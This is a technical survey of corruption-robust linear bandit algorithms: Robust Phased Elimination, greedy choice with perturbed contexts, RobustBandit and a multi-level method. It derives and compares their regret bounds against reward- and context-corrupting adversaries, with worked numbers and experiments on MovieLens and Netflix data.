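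The main step of the proof bounds the error in the estimated reward of any surviving action b. This error has two parts,

⟨b, θ̂ − θ⟩ = Σₛ (bᵀV⁻¹Aₛ) εₛ + Σₛ (bᵀV⁻¹Aₛ) cₛ.

The design guarantees that bᵀV⁻¹b is at most 2d/m, and a standard concentration inequality then limits the noise part to √((4d/m) log(1/δ)).

To bound the error from corruption, Bogunovic and colleagues group the corruption by action. The corruption of any one action's rewards totals at most C, and the learner has played that action at least νm times, so the average corruption per play is at most C/(νm). This lets them treat the corruption as misspecification with ε = C/(νm). Lattimore and colleagues had shown that misspecification of size ε shifts an estimate by at most ε√(2du/m), where u is the number of rounds in the epoch. With ν = 1/m₀, the shift is at most (C m₀/m)√(8d), which is of order d^(3/2) C/m because m₀ is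 of order d.

The threshold is twice the error bound. The best action can appear to trail another by at most this threshold, so with high probability it survives every epoch. Any other surviving action is truly worse than the best by at most four times the error bound.

The additive form of the regret bound now follows from the doubling. After an epoch with parameter m, corruption can leave surviving actions that lose order d^(3/2) C/m per round. The next epoch has at most 8m rounds, so it adds regret of order d^(3/2) C, regardless of m. Summing over at most log₂ T epochs gives the second term of the theorem. The regret from noise in each epoch grows like √m, so the last epochs dominate its sum, which gives the first term.

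The proof allows for the full corruption budget C in every epoch, although C limits the total corruption across all epochs. The learner cannot tell which epoch the attacker has chosen, so every threshold must be wide enough for an attack that uses the whole budget.

### Why the exponent is 3/2, and how to lower it

The proof groups the lies by action and bounds the total for each action by C, as if the attacker could use its whole budget on every supported action at once. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. A single lie c about action a moves the estimate for b by c · bᵀV⁻¹a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, bᵀV⁻¹a is at most the product of the two actions' uncertainties, which is at most 2d/m. Together, the lies therefore move the estimate by at most 2dC/m.

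Liu and colleagues bound corruption in this way. Their algorithm also uses phased elimination, but it draws each action at random from an exactly optimal design instead of fixing the number of plays. The random draws matter mainly against a weak adversary. A single corrupted reward has an effect of at most d/m per unit of corruption, and the regret bound has dC log T instead of d^(3/2) C log T.

The same step works for Robust Phased Elimination because its estimator is least squares. With a threshold narrowed to match, its corruption term also falls to order dC log T. This argument doesn't need the minimum number of plays, because a near-optimal design already limits the influence of each observation. The published analysis needs the minimum only because of how it groups the corruptions.

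At d = 10, m₀ is about 753, so the published bound on the shift is about 6,740 C/m, 337 times the direct bound of 20 C/m. With all the constants in the published proof, the corruption term of the regret bound for T = 1,000,000 is about 4.3 million per unit of C. Regret in this setting cannot exceed 2 million, so the bound is uninformative once C reaches 0.5. With the direct argument, the term is about 12,800 per unit of C, or 1.3 million at C = 100, which is below the maximum but still a poor estimate of the actual regret.

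*A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (2022) extends the method beyond linear rewards. Part of the paper approximates the reward function by a linear function of a larger number of features, then runs Robust Phased Elimination on those features, changing only the threshold for discarding actions.

### Every algorithm can lose dC

Even with the better exponent, the corruption term contains a factor of d that isn't necessary for bandits with two actions. Theorem 3 of Bogunovic and colleagues shows that this factor is unavoidable against a strong adversary, even when C is known.

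Let the actions be the d coordinate vectors, and let there be no noise. Exactly one action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, so there are d possible problems, one for each choice of good action. Whenever the learner plays the good action, the attacker lowers its reward to 0. Each change uses 1 unit of the corruption budget C, which we take to be a whole number, so the attacker can do this C times. The other actions need no corruption because their reward is already 0.

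The learner therefore sees only zeros until it has played the good action C times. After Cd/2 rounds, it can have played at most half of the actions C times or more. If the good action is in the other half, the learner has played it fewer than C times and has no information about where it is. The learner has then lost 1 in all but fewer than C of these rounds, so its regret is of order dC unless d is very small. For at least one position of the good action, the learner incurs this regret with probability at least one half.

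With d = 10 and C = 100, the learner can play at most five of the ten actions 100 times each in the first 500 rounds. If the good action is among the other five, the learner has lost at least 401 by then, and the attacker has some of its budget left.

The attack needs little corruption because the attacker sees the action before deciding whether to corrupt the reward. An attacker that had to commit beforehand would also have to use some of its corruption budget on rounds in which the learner plays a different action.

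Together with the usual lower bound for uncorrupted linear bandits, this gives d√T + dC as the least regret an algorithm can guarantee over general action sets. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses the same benchmark for a harder problem in which an adversary also chooses a new θ in every round. For k actions, its algorithm has regret of order √(dT log k) + dC, up to logarithms, so allowing θ to change does not increase the regret caused by corruption.

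### Guessing an unknown budget

The threshold for discarding actions contains C, which a learner will seldom know. A safe upper bound would do, but the margin costs regret even without an attack, so a very cautious bound is expensive. The second variant of Robust Phased Elimination replaces C in epoch h, counted from 0, by a guess:

Ĉₕ = min{ √T/(m₀ log₂ T), m₀√d · T/2ʰ }.

The first expression caps the guess Ĉ. A margin based on Ĉ adds regret of order m₀√d Ĉ per epoch. Under the cap this is at most √(dT)/log₂ T, so over all epochs the margins add regret of at most order √(dT), which is about what the learner would incur without corruption. The second expression halves with every epoch, so the learner allows for more corruption early on, when epochs are short and a few corrupted rewards can change an estimate a great deal, and for less later.

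As long as the guess is at least C, the best action survives as before. In later epochs the guess may be too low, and the attacker can then get the best action discarded. The damage is limited, however. The action that displaces it looked better only because of the lies, and lies with total size C can hide a difference of at most order m₀√d C/m. The learner loses this amount in each of the remaining rounds. But if C exceeds the halving expression, few doublings remain, and the last epoch can be longer than the current one by a factor of at most C/(m₀√d). Multiplying the loss per round by the number of remaining rounds gives

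(m₀√d C/m) × m · C/(m₀√d) = C².

The attacker may cause the best remaining action to be eliminated again in a later epoch, but each further loss is about half as large as the previous one, so the total stays of order C². The bound in Theorem 2 is therefore the bound in Theorem 1 plus a C² term. Another lower bound in the same paper shows that when C is unknown, any learner with near-optimal regret without corruption must incur a penalty of roughly this size.

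Theorem 2 carries a condition, though: C must be at most √T/(m₀ log T). For T = 1,000,000 and d = 10 this is

1,000 / (753 × 13.8) ≈ 0.1,

or 0.07 with the logarithm to base 2 that the proof uses. An attacker with such a budget could not even turn one click into a non-click. To admit C = 100, the theorem needs a horizon of about ten trillion rounds.

At this scale, the learner also uses a guess of 0.07 in every epoch, because the guess is capped at 0.07 and the halving expression never falls below m₀√d, or about 2,400. The variant for an unknown budget is then identical to the one for a known budget of 0.07, and the argument behind the C² term does not apply. The halving would need more than 10¹⁵ rounds to have any effect.

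Much of this is due to the constant 18 in m₀. At d = 10, m₀ allows for 753 actions, but an exactly optimal design needs at most 55. Even with 55 in place of m₀, the condition would hold only for C up to about 1. Theorem 2 therefore describes how regret scales as T grows, but gives no guarantee for an attack of realistic size over a million rounds. For larger C, Bogunovic and colleagues state a version in which the last term is C²d²(log T)². At C = 100 and d = 10, C²d² alone is a million, and the full term is over 100 million.

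### The experiment

Bogunovic and colleagues say they chose the parameters to simplify the analysis, and they changed several for their simulations. They set m₀ = d, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, used Ĉₕ = min{√T, T/2ʰ} as the guess, and reduced the corruption term of the threshold to 4√d Ĉₕ/m. In five dimensions this term is about 9Ĉₕ/m, while the direct argument with an exactly optimal design requires 10C/m. When the guess is right, the margin used in the simulations is therefore close to one that theory can justify.

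This is the same test in which LinUCB's two worst runs showed linear regret, with d = 5, k = 50, T = 40,000 and a corruption budget of C = 150. At these settings, Theorem 2 applies only when C is at most about 0.05, so the experiment tests the general method at a budget about 3,000 times larger than the theorem covers.

The attacks were Flip-θ and Top-N, with N = 3 and N = 5. The attacker started in the first round against LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the non-robust version of Phased Elimination. Starting that early would have been a poor strategy against Robust Phased Elimination, whose thresholds are very wide at first, so the attacker waited for the first epoch in which the guess was below 150. With these settings, that is the tenth epoch, where the guess falls to 78. This made the test harder for the robust algorithm, because the attacker knew when the algorithm's defences were too weak.

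By the end, all the algorithms had similar average regret, but they differed in how much their regret varied across runs. Thompson sampling, like LinUCB, did well when the attack failed and badly when it succeeded, and its regret was also still growing linearly in its two worst runs. The regret curve for Robust Phased Elimination had flattened out even in the two worst of its ten runs. Repeating the experiment with 40 runs gave similar results for the worst four.

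When the learner was given the budget C, results were broadly the same, except that regret without an attack was considerably lower. With no attack, C = 0, so the learner can discard actions much sooner.

These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees low regret with high probability but implies little about average regret. They also show a drawback of this protection, since Robust Phased Elimination does no better than LinUCB in a typical run. Bogunovic and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that algorithms with better performance over realistic horizons may exist.

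### Why the set of actions has to stay fixed

Each epoch begins with a plan, such as playing (1, 0) and (0, 1) 100 times each. The learner can carry it out only if both actions remain available for the whole epoch. On a news site, an article's vector also depends on the user, so each user brings a new set of vectors and the planned ones may never appear again.

Elimination has the same difficulty. Discarding an action is useful because the learner can ignore it when it appears again. If the action vectors are new in every round, knowing which earlier ones were discarded doesn't help the learner choose.

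The proof depends on the fixed set too. The bound of 2d/m on squared uncertainty holds for the actions the learner used to compute the design. A later action may point in a direction that none of these covered, and both noise and corruption can then distort its estimated reward by much more than the threshold allows. Lattimore and colleagues remark that phased elimination is not easy to adapt to contextual problems, where researchers usually use optimistic methods instead. For contextual problems, Bogunovic and colleagues used no deliberate exploration.

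## Greedy choice when contexts vary enough

The greedy algorithm is LinUCB without the exploration bonus. In each round it fits θ̂ₜ to all past rewards by ordinary least squares and plays the available action with the highest estimated reward. It does nothing to counter corrupted rewards and does not use the budget C. Bogunovic and colleagues still proved an additive regret bound for it against a strong adversary, provided that the contexts vary randomly enough.

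Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, studied the algorithm for a different reason. They asked when a learner can do without exploration, which in a clinical trial can mean giving a patient a drug that looks worse on current evidence, for the benefit of later patients. Bogunovic and colleagues take their model of contexts and most of their proof from that paper.

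With a fixed set of actions, greedy choice often fails even on uncorrupted data. If the best action gives a reward of 0 on its first trial and another gives 1, the learner may never try the best action again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, trace such failures to *decoys*. A decoy is a false reward function that makes an inferior action look best while giving the correct expected reward for that action. Once the learner's estimate matches a decoy, the new data it collects are consistent with that decoy. In a discretised version of the problem, almost every linear bandit with fixed actions has a decoy. The false vector θ′ in the attack by Wang and colleagues is also a decoy, so an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that would otherwise require bad luck.

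### The diversity condition

The contexts start as k mean vectors μ of length at most 1, which may be arbitrary and may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each vector then receives an independent random perturbation ξ with mean zero, and the learner sees the resulting actions a = μ + ξ.

To learn all of θ, the learner needs to play actions that vary in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of E[aaᵀ] measures this: it is the average squared component of a in the direction where that average is lowest. But the learner only sees rewards for the actions it selects, and it selects those whose perturbations happen to point along θ̂. Kannan and colleagues therefore impose the condition on selected actions. A distribution of perturbations is *(r, λ₀)-diverse* if

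λ_min( E[ aaᵀ | ⟨θ̂, ξ⟩ ≥ b ] ) ≥ λ₀

for every μ, every θ̂ and every threshold b ≤ r‖θ̂‖. The threshold is the amount by which the perturbation must raise an action's estimated reward for that action to beat the others. So whatever the learner currently believes, the actions it picks must still have an average squared component of at least λ₀ in every direction.

The main example is Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation η in each coordinate. Selection leaves their variance at η² in directions perpendicular to θ̂ but reduces it along θ̂, because a normal variable that exceeds a high threshold usually lies just above it. This is why the condition needs the cap r. Over T rounds, thresholds up to about η√(2 log T) matter, so λ₀ is of order η²/log T. For a million rounds, the highest threshold is 5.3 standard deviations, which leaves about 3% of the original variance.

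λ₀ also cannot exceed 1/d, because the squared components of an action of length at most 1 along d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1.

### Why a fixed budget of lies loses its effect

Theorem 5 of Bogunovic and colleagues assumes diverse perturbations that stay within r ≤ 1 with probability at least 1 − 1/T, and actions of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is then at most of order

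(1/λ₀) · ( √(dT log(dT/δ)) + C log T ),

apart from smaller terms. At C = 0 this is the bound of Kannan and colleagues.

The proof starts from the regret of a single round. The learner preferred aₜ to the best action a*, so ⟨θ̂ₜ, a*⟩ ≤ ⟨θ̂ₜ, aₜ⟩, and hence

⟨θ, a* − aₜ⟩ ≤ ⟨θ − θ̂ₜ, a*⟩ + ⟨θ̂ₜ − θ, aₜ⟩ ≤ 2‖θ̂ₜ − θ‖.

It is therefore enough to show that the estimate converges. Noise and lies shift it by Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ aₛ(εₛ + cₛ), where Vₜ is the data matrix without the ridge term. The vectors aₛcₛ add up to a vector of length at most C, and Vₜ⁻¹ stretches any vector by a factor of at most 1/λ_min(Vₜ). With a standard bound on the noise, this gives

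‖θ̂ₜ − θ‖ ≤ ( √(2dt log(td/δ)) + C ) / λ_min(Vₜ).

Diverse contexts make λ_min(Vₜ), the denominator in the corruption error bound, grow over time. Each round adds aₜaₜᵀ to the data matrix Vₜ, and after an initial period λ_min(Vₜ) is at least λ₀t/16 with high probability. The attacker can't prevent this by manipulating the estimate θ̂, because the diversity condition holds for every possible θ̂. The corruption error is therefore at most 16C/(λ₀t), and summing 1/t over the rounds gives the factor log T. The noise error shrinks like 1/√t and adds up to order √T.

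The two-action example shows this dilution. Let θ = (0.7, 0.4) with no reward noise, and suppose the attacker reduces the first action's reward to about 0 whenever the learner plays it. With fixed actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single corrupted reward makes the learner estimate the first action at about 0 and the second at 0.4, so it never tries the first again.

Now add Gaussian perturbations with η = 0.1. The second action is no longer exactly (0, 1), and its small first component reveals something about the first coordinate of θ. On average, each play adds 0.01 to the corresponding entry of the data matrix. After m lies and n plays of the second action, the estimate of the first coordinate is about

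0.7 × 0.01n / (m + 0.01n),

which passes 0.4 once n exceeds 133m. Each lie therefore keeps the learner away from the first action for about 133 rounds. A budget of C = 100 pays for 143 lies, which last about 19,000 rounds and cost the learner about 5,700. Over a million rounds with fixed actions, the one lie would have cost it 300,000.

The corruption term is linear in C even though the learner does not know C. This is consistent with the C² penalty for an unknown budget, because the lower bound behind that penalty uses two fixed actions where playing one gives no information about the other, and diverse contexts rule out such cases. Regret of order C is unavoidable even with diverse contexts, since an attacker can hide θ for the first C rounds.

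The factor 1/λ₀ makes the bound large when λ₀ is small. For T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, with constants and logarithms dropped, the two terms are 31,600 and 1,000 at the largest possible value, λ₀ = 0.1. With Gaussian perturbations of η = 0.05, they are about 1.3 million and 40,000, while the maximum possible regret is 2 million. With the proof's constants included, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after roughly 100 million rounds, even at λ₀ = 0.1.

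### Tests with synthetic contexts and film ratings

In the synthetic experiment of Bogunovic and colleagues, the context for each of the k = 25 actions was a fixed random centre plus fresh Gaussian noise each round, with a typical length of η. The experiment ran for T = 5,000 rounds with a corruption budget of C = 50. Under the Flip-θ attack, regret was still growing linearly at the end of the run when η was 0, but had almost stopped growing when η was 0.5.

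Greedy's regret after 3,500 rounds also rose linearly with C at η = 0.5, as the theorem predicts. With C = 150, the results were worst and most variable at η = 0 and changed little above a certain η. However, η = 0.5 isn't a small perturbation, because the centres have a typical length of 0.58 and the random part of each context was therefore nearly as long as the fixed part.

The second experiment used the MovieLens ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. A matrix factorisation turned each film and each user into a vector with 15 coordinates. Each run took one user's vector as θ and offered the learner 30 random films per round, for T = 20,000 rounds with C = 150. The experiment added no noise, so the only variation came from the changing selection of films. Greedy had very low regret when there was no attack, and it recovered from the attacks.

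LinUCB and Thompson sampling also recovered in both experiments, although Theorem 5 covers only the greedy algorithm. A result of Slivkins and colleagues for honest data suggests why. They prove that greedy choice succeeds only on problems without decoys, and that any algorithm succeeds on these problems if it stops playing actions it has confidently identified as inferior. The recovery may therefore be due more to the contexts than to the greedy rule.

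### Do real contexts satisfy the condition?

Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022) object in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* that the condition rarely holds, because the actions a learner plays are a highly biased sample of those available. Without diversity, λ₀ is 0 and the bound is meaningless. He et al. also call the assumption "stringent".

Selection bias alone doesn't invalidate the theorem, because its condition applies to the selected actions. Gaussian perturbations satisfy this condition, but real contexts may not vary this way in every direction. Wu, Yang and Shen (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts*, consider a related assumption reasonable because an arm that is best in one context should also be best in slightly different ones, and slightly changing a vector is enough to produce vectors that span the whole space.

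But some features don't vary even slightly. Slivkins and colleagues give an example in which one action is always (0, …, 0, 1) and all others have a last coordinate of 0. A greedy learner that wrongly estimates the last coordinate of θ as −1 never plays that action, and rewards from the other actions can't correct the estimate. The only product in a category would have such a vector.

Read strictly, the condition also fails for the film data. If an estimate θ̂ ranks one film above all the others and only that film passes the threshold, the selected vector is always the same, so E[aaᵀ] has rank one and its smallest eigenvalue is 0. The objection of Ding and colleagues therefore applies to the MovieLens experiment itself. Theorem 5 gives no guarantee for that experiment, although the algorithm did recover in it.

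The random selection of films probably explains this. For a given estimate, the best of 30 random films ranks on average about 54th among the 1,682, so the learner plays many different films and its data matrix can grow in all 15 directions. The regret proof needs only that growth, and the diversity condition is one way to guarantee it. A learner could monitor the data matrix's smallest eigenvalue during a run, since the matrix depends only on the actions.

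Recovery from a handful of attacks is much weaker evidence than a bound that covers every possible attack. Bogunovic and colleagues say that their attacks may not be optimal and that stronger ones might cause linear regret on these data. For example, an attacker who knew the film vectors could steer θ̂ towards a direction in which the highest-ranked films are nearly alike, so that the learner's choices would reveal little about the rest of θ. They did not test such an attack.

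Ding and colleagues also question whether greedy choice is optimal under diversity, because Wu and colleagues proved that a variant of LinUCB has constant regret (regret that doesn't grow with T) when contexts are diverse. That result assumes uncorrupted rewards, a separate parameter vector for each arm, and a best arm that leads by at least a fixed gap in every context. Gaussian perturbations rule out such a gap because they sometimes bring the two best arms arbitrarily close together.

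A closer comparison favours the greedy algorithm. In *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) study uncorrupted rewards and perturbed contexts, and average regret over a prior distribution for θ. They prove that a greedy learner which updates its estimate in small batches matches any other algorithm on the same problem, up to logarithmic factors. If the perturbations are independent across a small number of actions, this average regret is at most of order T^(1/3). For a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100, whereas √T is 1,000. The first term of Theorem 5 may therefore overstate the algorithm's regret in such cases.

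Ding and colleagues tested a version of the film problem with much less variation. They drew 20 films at the start of each run, and the learner chose among them for a million rounds with C = 100. Under attack, greedy choice, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all had higher regret than Ding and colleagues' own algorithm, RobustBandit, which needs no assumption about diversity.

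## RobustBandit: a larger exploration bonus and a learned guess of the budget

When the available actions change from round to round, a learner can't plan its plays in advance, and the contexts may not vary enough for greedy choice to work. The simplest remaining defence is to give LinUCB a larger exploration bonus. If the learner knows the budget C, it can widen the confidence ellipsoid enough to contain the true θ with the usual high probability, despite the corrupted rewards. Ding and colleagues prove a regret bound for this defence, and their algorithm RobustBandit extends the defence to an unknown budget.

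### How much wider the ellipsoid has to be

The false rewards shift the estimate by Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ aₛcₛ. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, the length of this shift is at most

Σₛ |cₛ| uₜ(aₛ) ≤ √(Σₛ cₛ²) · √(Σₛ uₜ(aₛ)²) ≤ C γₜ, with γₜ = √(Σₛ uₛ(aₛ)²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because an action's uncertainty never increases as data accumulate, and because the square root of a sum of squares is at most the sum of the absolute values. Lemma 1 of Ding and colleagues follows: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated reward of every action a is within (β + γₜC) uₜ(a) of its true reward. The elliptical potential lemma implies that γₜ is of order √d, whatever the learner plays.

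The learner now plays the action with the largest

⟨θ̂ₜ, a⟩ + (β + γₜC′) uₜ(a),

where C′ is its upper bound on C. The same chain of inequalities as for LinUCB limits the regret of a round to

(2β + γₜ(C′ + C)) uₜ(aₜ) + γₜ(C − C′) uₜ(a*).

With no allowance for corruption (C′ = 0), the second term is the one through which an attacker can cause linear regret. When C′ is at least C, it is zero or negative and drops out. The remaining term involves only actions the learner has played, and their uncertainties add up to at most γ√T, where γ is the final value of γₜ. This gives Theorem 1,

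R ≤ (2β + γ(C + C′)) γ√T,

which is of order d(C + 1)√T if C′ is close to C. The bound holds against a strong adversary and for any sequence of action sets. But the corruption term is multiplicative.

Part of this term comes from the way Ding and colleagues bound the shift. The simpler bound that He and colleagues use, which is C when λ = 1, avoids the factor γₜ. A third bound uses an assumption that Ding and colleagues make themselves, that falsified rewards stay between 0 and 1. No single change can then exceed 1, so Σₛ cₛ² is at most C rather than C², and the shift is at most γₜ√C. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* also keeps the sum of squares and so obtains a corruption term of at most order d√(CT). For T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, without constants and logarithms, the three choices compare as follows:

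| Allowance added to β | Corruption term in the regret | Size |
|---|---|---|
| γₜC | dC√T | 1,000,000 |
| C | C√(dT) | 316,000 |
| γₜ√C | d√(CT) | 100,000 |

The wider ellipsoid increases regret even when nobody attacks. In the earlier example with actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and θ = (0.7, 0.4), ordinary LinUCB has a radius of about 7.1 after a million rounds and has played the worse action roughly 530 times, for a regret of 160. If it adds C = 100 to the radius, the worse action's bonus outweighs the 0.3 difference in expected reward for much longer. The learner then plays that action about 68,000 times, for a regret of about 20,000.

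### A limit for every widened ellipsoid

No choice of radius makes the corruption term additive. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves this in an appendix with a noiseless one-dimensional example where θ = 1.

For the first 50 rounds the learner can choose between −1 and 1, and the attacker reverses the sign of every reward. Each of these changes has size 2, so they use up a budget of C = 100. From then on all rewards are honest, but the available actions are −ε and ε for some small ε. After m honest rounds, the estimate of θ has the same sign as

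−50 + mε²,

because least squares weights each observation by the squared length of its action. The estimate therefore stays negative until m reaches 50/ε². Meanwhile the learner plays −ε and loses 2ε per round.

No bonus can correct this, however large, because −ε and ε have the same uncertainty and so receive the same bonus. The learner therefore follows the sign of its estimate. With ε = 0.0071, the estimate stays negative for about a million rounds, and the regret is about 14,000. In general, the regret is of order √(CT), even if the learner knows C.

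The false rewards do so much damage because they are paired with long action vectors, and one such observation outweighs 20,000 uncorrupted ones from the later rounds. He et al. obtain an additive bound by giving less weight to observations whose action was uncertain when the learner played it.

### Candidate budgets and a flawed proof

A learner that doesn't know C could try several guesses and see which one leads to the most reward. Ding and colleagues use the candidates 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to at least 2kT. For T = 1,000,000 and k = 20 actions, this gives 28 candidates. If C is at least 1 and within this range, one candidate lies between C and 2C. For example, if C = 100, that candidate is 128.

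EXP3 chooses among the candidates. It gives every candidate j a weight wⱼ, initially 1, and draws one with probability

pⱼ = α/N + (1 − α) wⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where N is the number of candidates and α the share of draws made uniformly at random. After the draw, LinUCB plays with the corresponding bonus. If it earns a reward y between 0 and 1, EXP3 multiplies the weight of the chosen candidate by exp(αy/(N pⱼ)) and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing by pⱼ makes up for the fact that a rarely drawn candidate has few chances to gain weight. EXP3 suits this task because its guarantee doesn't assume that a candidate's rewards follow a fixed distribution, and an attacker can easily make them change over time.

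In the first version of their paper (2021), Ding and colleagues drew a new candidate in every round and let all candidates share one regression. They gave this algorithm a regret bound of order d(C + 1)√T, as if the learner knew C. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a flaw in the proof. Theorem 1 applies to a learner that uses the right candidate in every round, but in this algorithm other candidates choose most of the actions.

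This matters because the elliptical potential lemma bounds only the uncertainties of actions the learner plays. When EXP3 draws the candidate 4, the learner might have played a different action under the candidate 128, and the lemma does not bound that action's uncertainty.

### Levels with fixed probabilities

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the probability of each guess in advance. Their algorithm has about log₂(2T) levels, or 21 for a million rounds. It uses level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and assigns the remaining rounds to level 1. It fits a separate regression to each level's rounds and one more to all the data.

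At level ℓ the learner considers only vectors that lie in both of two ellipsoids. The first is centred on the estimate from all the data and is wide enough for corruption of 2^ℓ. The second is centred on the level's own estimate and allows for only a logarithmic amount of corruption. If the two ellipsoids don't overlap, the learner uses the overlap from the next level up. It then plays the action with the highest reward under any vector in the overlap.

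The narrow second ellipsoid is safe at high levels because these levels receive little of the corruption, as in the parallel elimination procedures of Lykouris and colleagues. With C = 100, level 7 is the first for which 2^ℓ exceeds C. The learner uses this level in one round out of 128, so the level's expected corruption is 100/128, or about 0.8.

At lower levels the learner may still act on a wrong estimate. The proof compares its action with the one it would have chosen at level 7. Since the learner uses level 7 with probability 1/128, the uncertainty of the level-7 action is at most 128 times the expected uncertainty of the action it plays, to which the lemma applies. This step and the wide ellipsoid each contribute a factor of order C, so the total regret is of order C²d√T. In the first version of the algorithm by Ding and colleagues, EXP3 guarantees each candidate a probability of only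 about 1/√T, so the same argument would multiply the bound by √T and make it useless.

For a known budget, Zhao and colleagues also widen the ellipsoid and obtain a term of order dC√T. Both of their algorithms use the variance σₜ² of the noise, which the learner sees after each play, to give noisier observations less weight. With a known budget, the bound becomes C(d√(Σₜ σₜ²) + R₀√(dT)), where R₀ now limits the size of the noise. If most rewards have little noise, this bound is smaller by a factor of up to √d.

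In the experiment with d = 20, the attacker reversed all expected rewards at the start of the run. The learner saw 20 new random actions in each round during the attack and the same 20 actions in every round after it. The varied actions help it learn the false θ quickly, and the fixed set then gives it few chances to correct the mistake. At corruption levels of 180 and above, the multi-level algorithm had far lower regret than OFUL and greedy choice, and only slightly higher regret than the algorithm that was given C. Without corruption, it had higher regret than OFUL.

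### Restarting the regression

In the published version of RobustBandit, Ding and colleagues solve the problem by restarting LinUCB. The algorithm divides the run into epochs of H rounds. At the start of each epoch, it deletes all data, and EXP3 draws one candidate for LinUCB to use throughout the epoch. EXP3 uses the epoch's total reward, scaled between 0 and 1, as that candidate's reward. This design comes from "bandit over bandit", a method for problems in which θ drifts over time.

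After a restart, no other candidate has influenced the regression, so Theorem 1 applies to each epoch separately. The regret has two main parts:

- If LinUCB used the right candidate in every epoch, it would lose order d(C + 1)√H per epoch. Over T/H epochs this is d(C + 1)T/√H.
- EXP3 has to find that candidate. Over n draws with rewards between 0 and 1, it loses order √n compared with the best fixed candidate. Here n is T/H and an epoch is worth up to H, so the loss is H√(T/H) = √(HT).

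EXP3's guarantee covers only the corrupted rewards, but these differ little from the true rewards here. Even if an attacker waits for EXP3 to draw a particular candidate before corrupting rewards, it can't change any epoch's total reward by more than C. Correcting for this adds at most order CT/H to the regret bound.

Longer epochs reduce the first part and increase the second. Without corruption, the two are equal when dT/√H = √(HT), that is, at H = d√T. This is the value Ding and colleagues choose, since they don't know C. Substituting it gives the leading term of their bound,

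√d (C + 1) T^(3/4) + d^(3/2) C T^(1/4).

The second term, dC√H, comes from adding up the corruption that actually occurs in each epoch. It is no larger than the first term as long as d is at most √T.

Restarts worsen the bound even without an attack. For T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, the bound at C = 0 is 100,000, compared with 10,000 for LinUCB. With corruption, the bound remains sublinear only if C grows more slowly than T^(1/4), the same condition as for the multi-level method of Zhao and colleagues. At C = 5, their bound is 250,000 and RobustBandit's is about 600,000. Both reach 1,000,000 at about C = 10. But Zhao and colleagues assume a weak adversary and measure corruption by C∞, so RobustBandit's guarantee covers attackers that theirs doesn't.

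### Attacks on the context

RobustBandit also has a guarantee against an attacker who falsifies the action vectors before the learner sees them. The attacker replaces each vector a by a false vector ã of length at most 1. The learner chooses among the false vectors and then receives an honest reward for the true one. Ding and colleagues define the cost of a round as

cₜ = Σ over a in Dₜ of ‖ã − a‖,

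and these costs may add up to at most C.

A false vector affects the regression in the same way as corrupting the reward by at most ‖ãₜ − aₜ‖, so Lemma 1 holds unchanged, with the false vectors in the data matrix. The proof of Theorem 1 then bounds the regret as if the false vectors were real. Switching back to the true vectors changes each round's regret by at most the distance between the false and true vectors of the best action, plus the same distance for the action played. This adds at most C over all rounds, so the order of the bound stays the same.

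The budget has to count changes to actions that the learner doesn't play. Otherwise an attacker could make the best action look worthless in every round, the learner would never choose it, and the attack would use none of the budget. But counting every action means that small changes add up. Moving 20 vectors by 0.05 each uses 1 unit, so a budget of 100 covers only 100 such rounds. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it is for rewards, where only the change to the played action counts. It also requires a finite number of actions. A context attack can use up to 2kT in total, so the list of candidates extends that far.

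### The experiments and the theorem

RobustBandit did better than greedy choice, LinUCB and Thompson sampling in the experiment on MovieLens film ratings. Ding and colleagues ran the same comparison on simulated vectors and on Netflix ratings. In all three cases they used T = 1,000,000 rounds, 20 actions, C = 100 and d = 10, and averaged the results over 10 repetitions. They kept only the 2,042 Netflix titles with more than 10,000 ratings. For the film data, θ was the average vector of 100 random users.

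The attacks in the published experiments alter only rewards. RobustBandit again had lower regret than the three standard algorithms, but the best performer was BOB-No-Restart, a variant that keeps EXP3 and the candidates but never deletes the data. This variant has no regret guarantee, because without restarts its proof would have the same gap that Zhao and colleagues found in the earlier proof.

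The comparison leaves out Robust Phased Elimination because it can't handle changing action sets. But the 20 films stayed the same throughout a run, so the comparison could have included the algorithm on two of the three datasets.

The 2021 version also tested the algorithm without restarts against context attacks, and it again had lower regret than the three standard algorithms. The attacker knew which candidate EXP3 had drawn, so it could predict the learner's action exactly, and it stretched that action's vector to four times its length. A typical vector in the simulated data has length 0.58, so one attack uses about 1.7 of the budget, which allows fewer than 60 attacks. The stretched vectors are also longer than 1, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

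Another simulation varied the budget C from 0 to 100,000. The algorithm without restarts did clearly better than the others up to about C = √T = 1,000. At much larger budgets, all the algorithms had linear regret under two of the three attacks.

The theorem can't explain these results. In this setting the leading term of the bound for RobustBandit is

√10 × 101 × 1,000,000^(3/4) ≈ 10,000,000,

without constants and logarithms. Since expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can lose more than 1,000,000. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about ten billion rounds.

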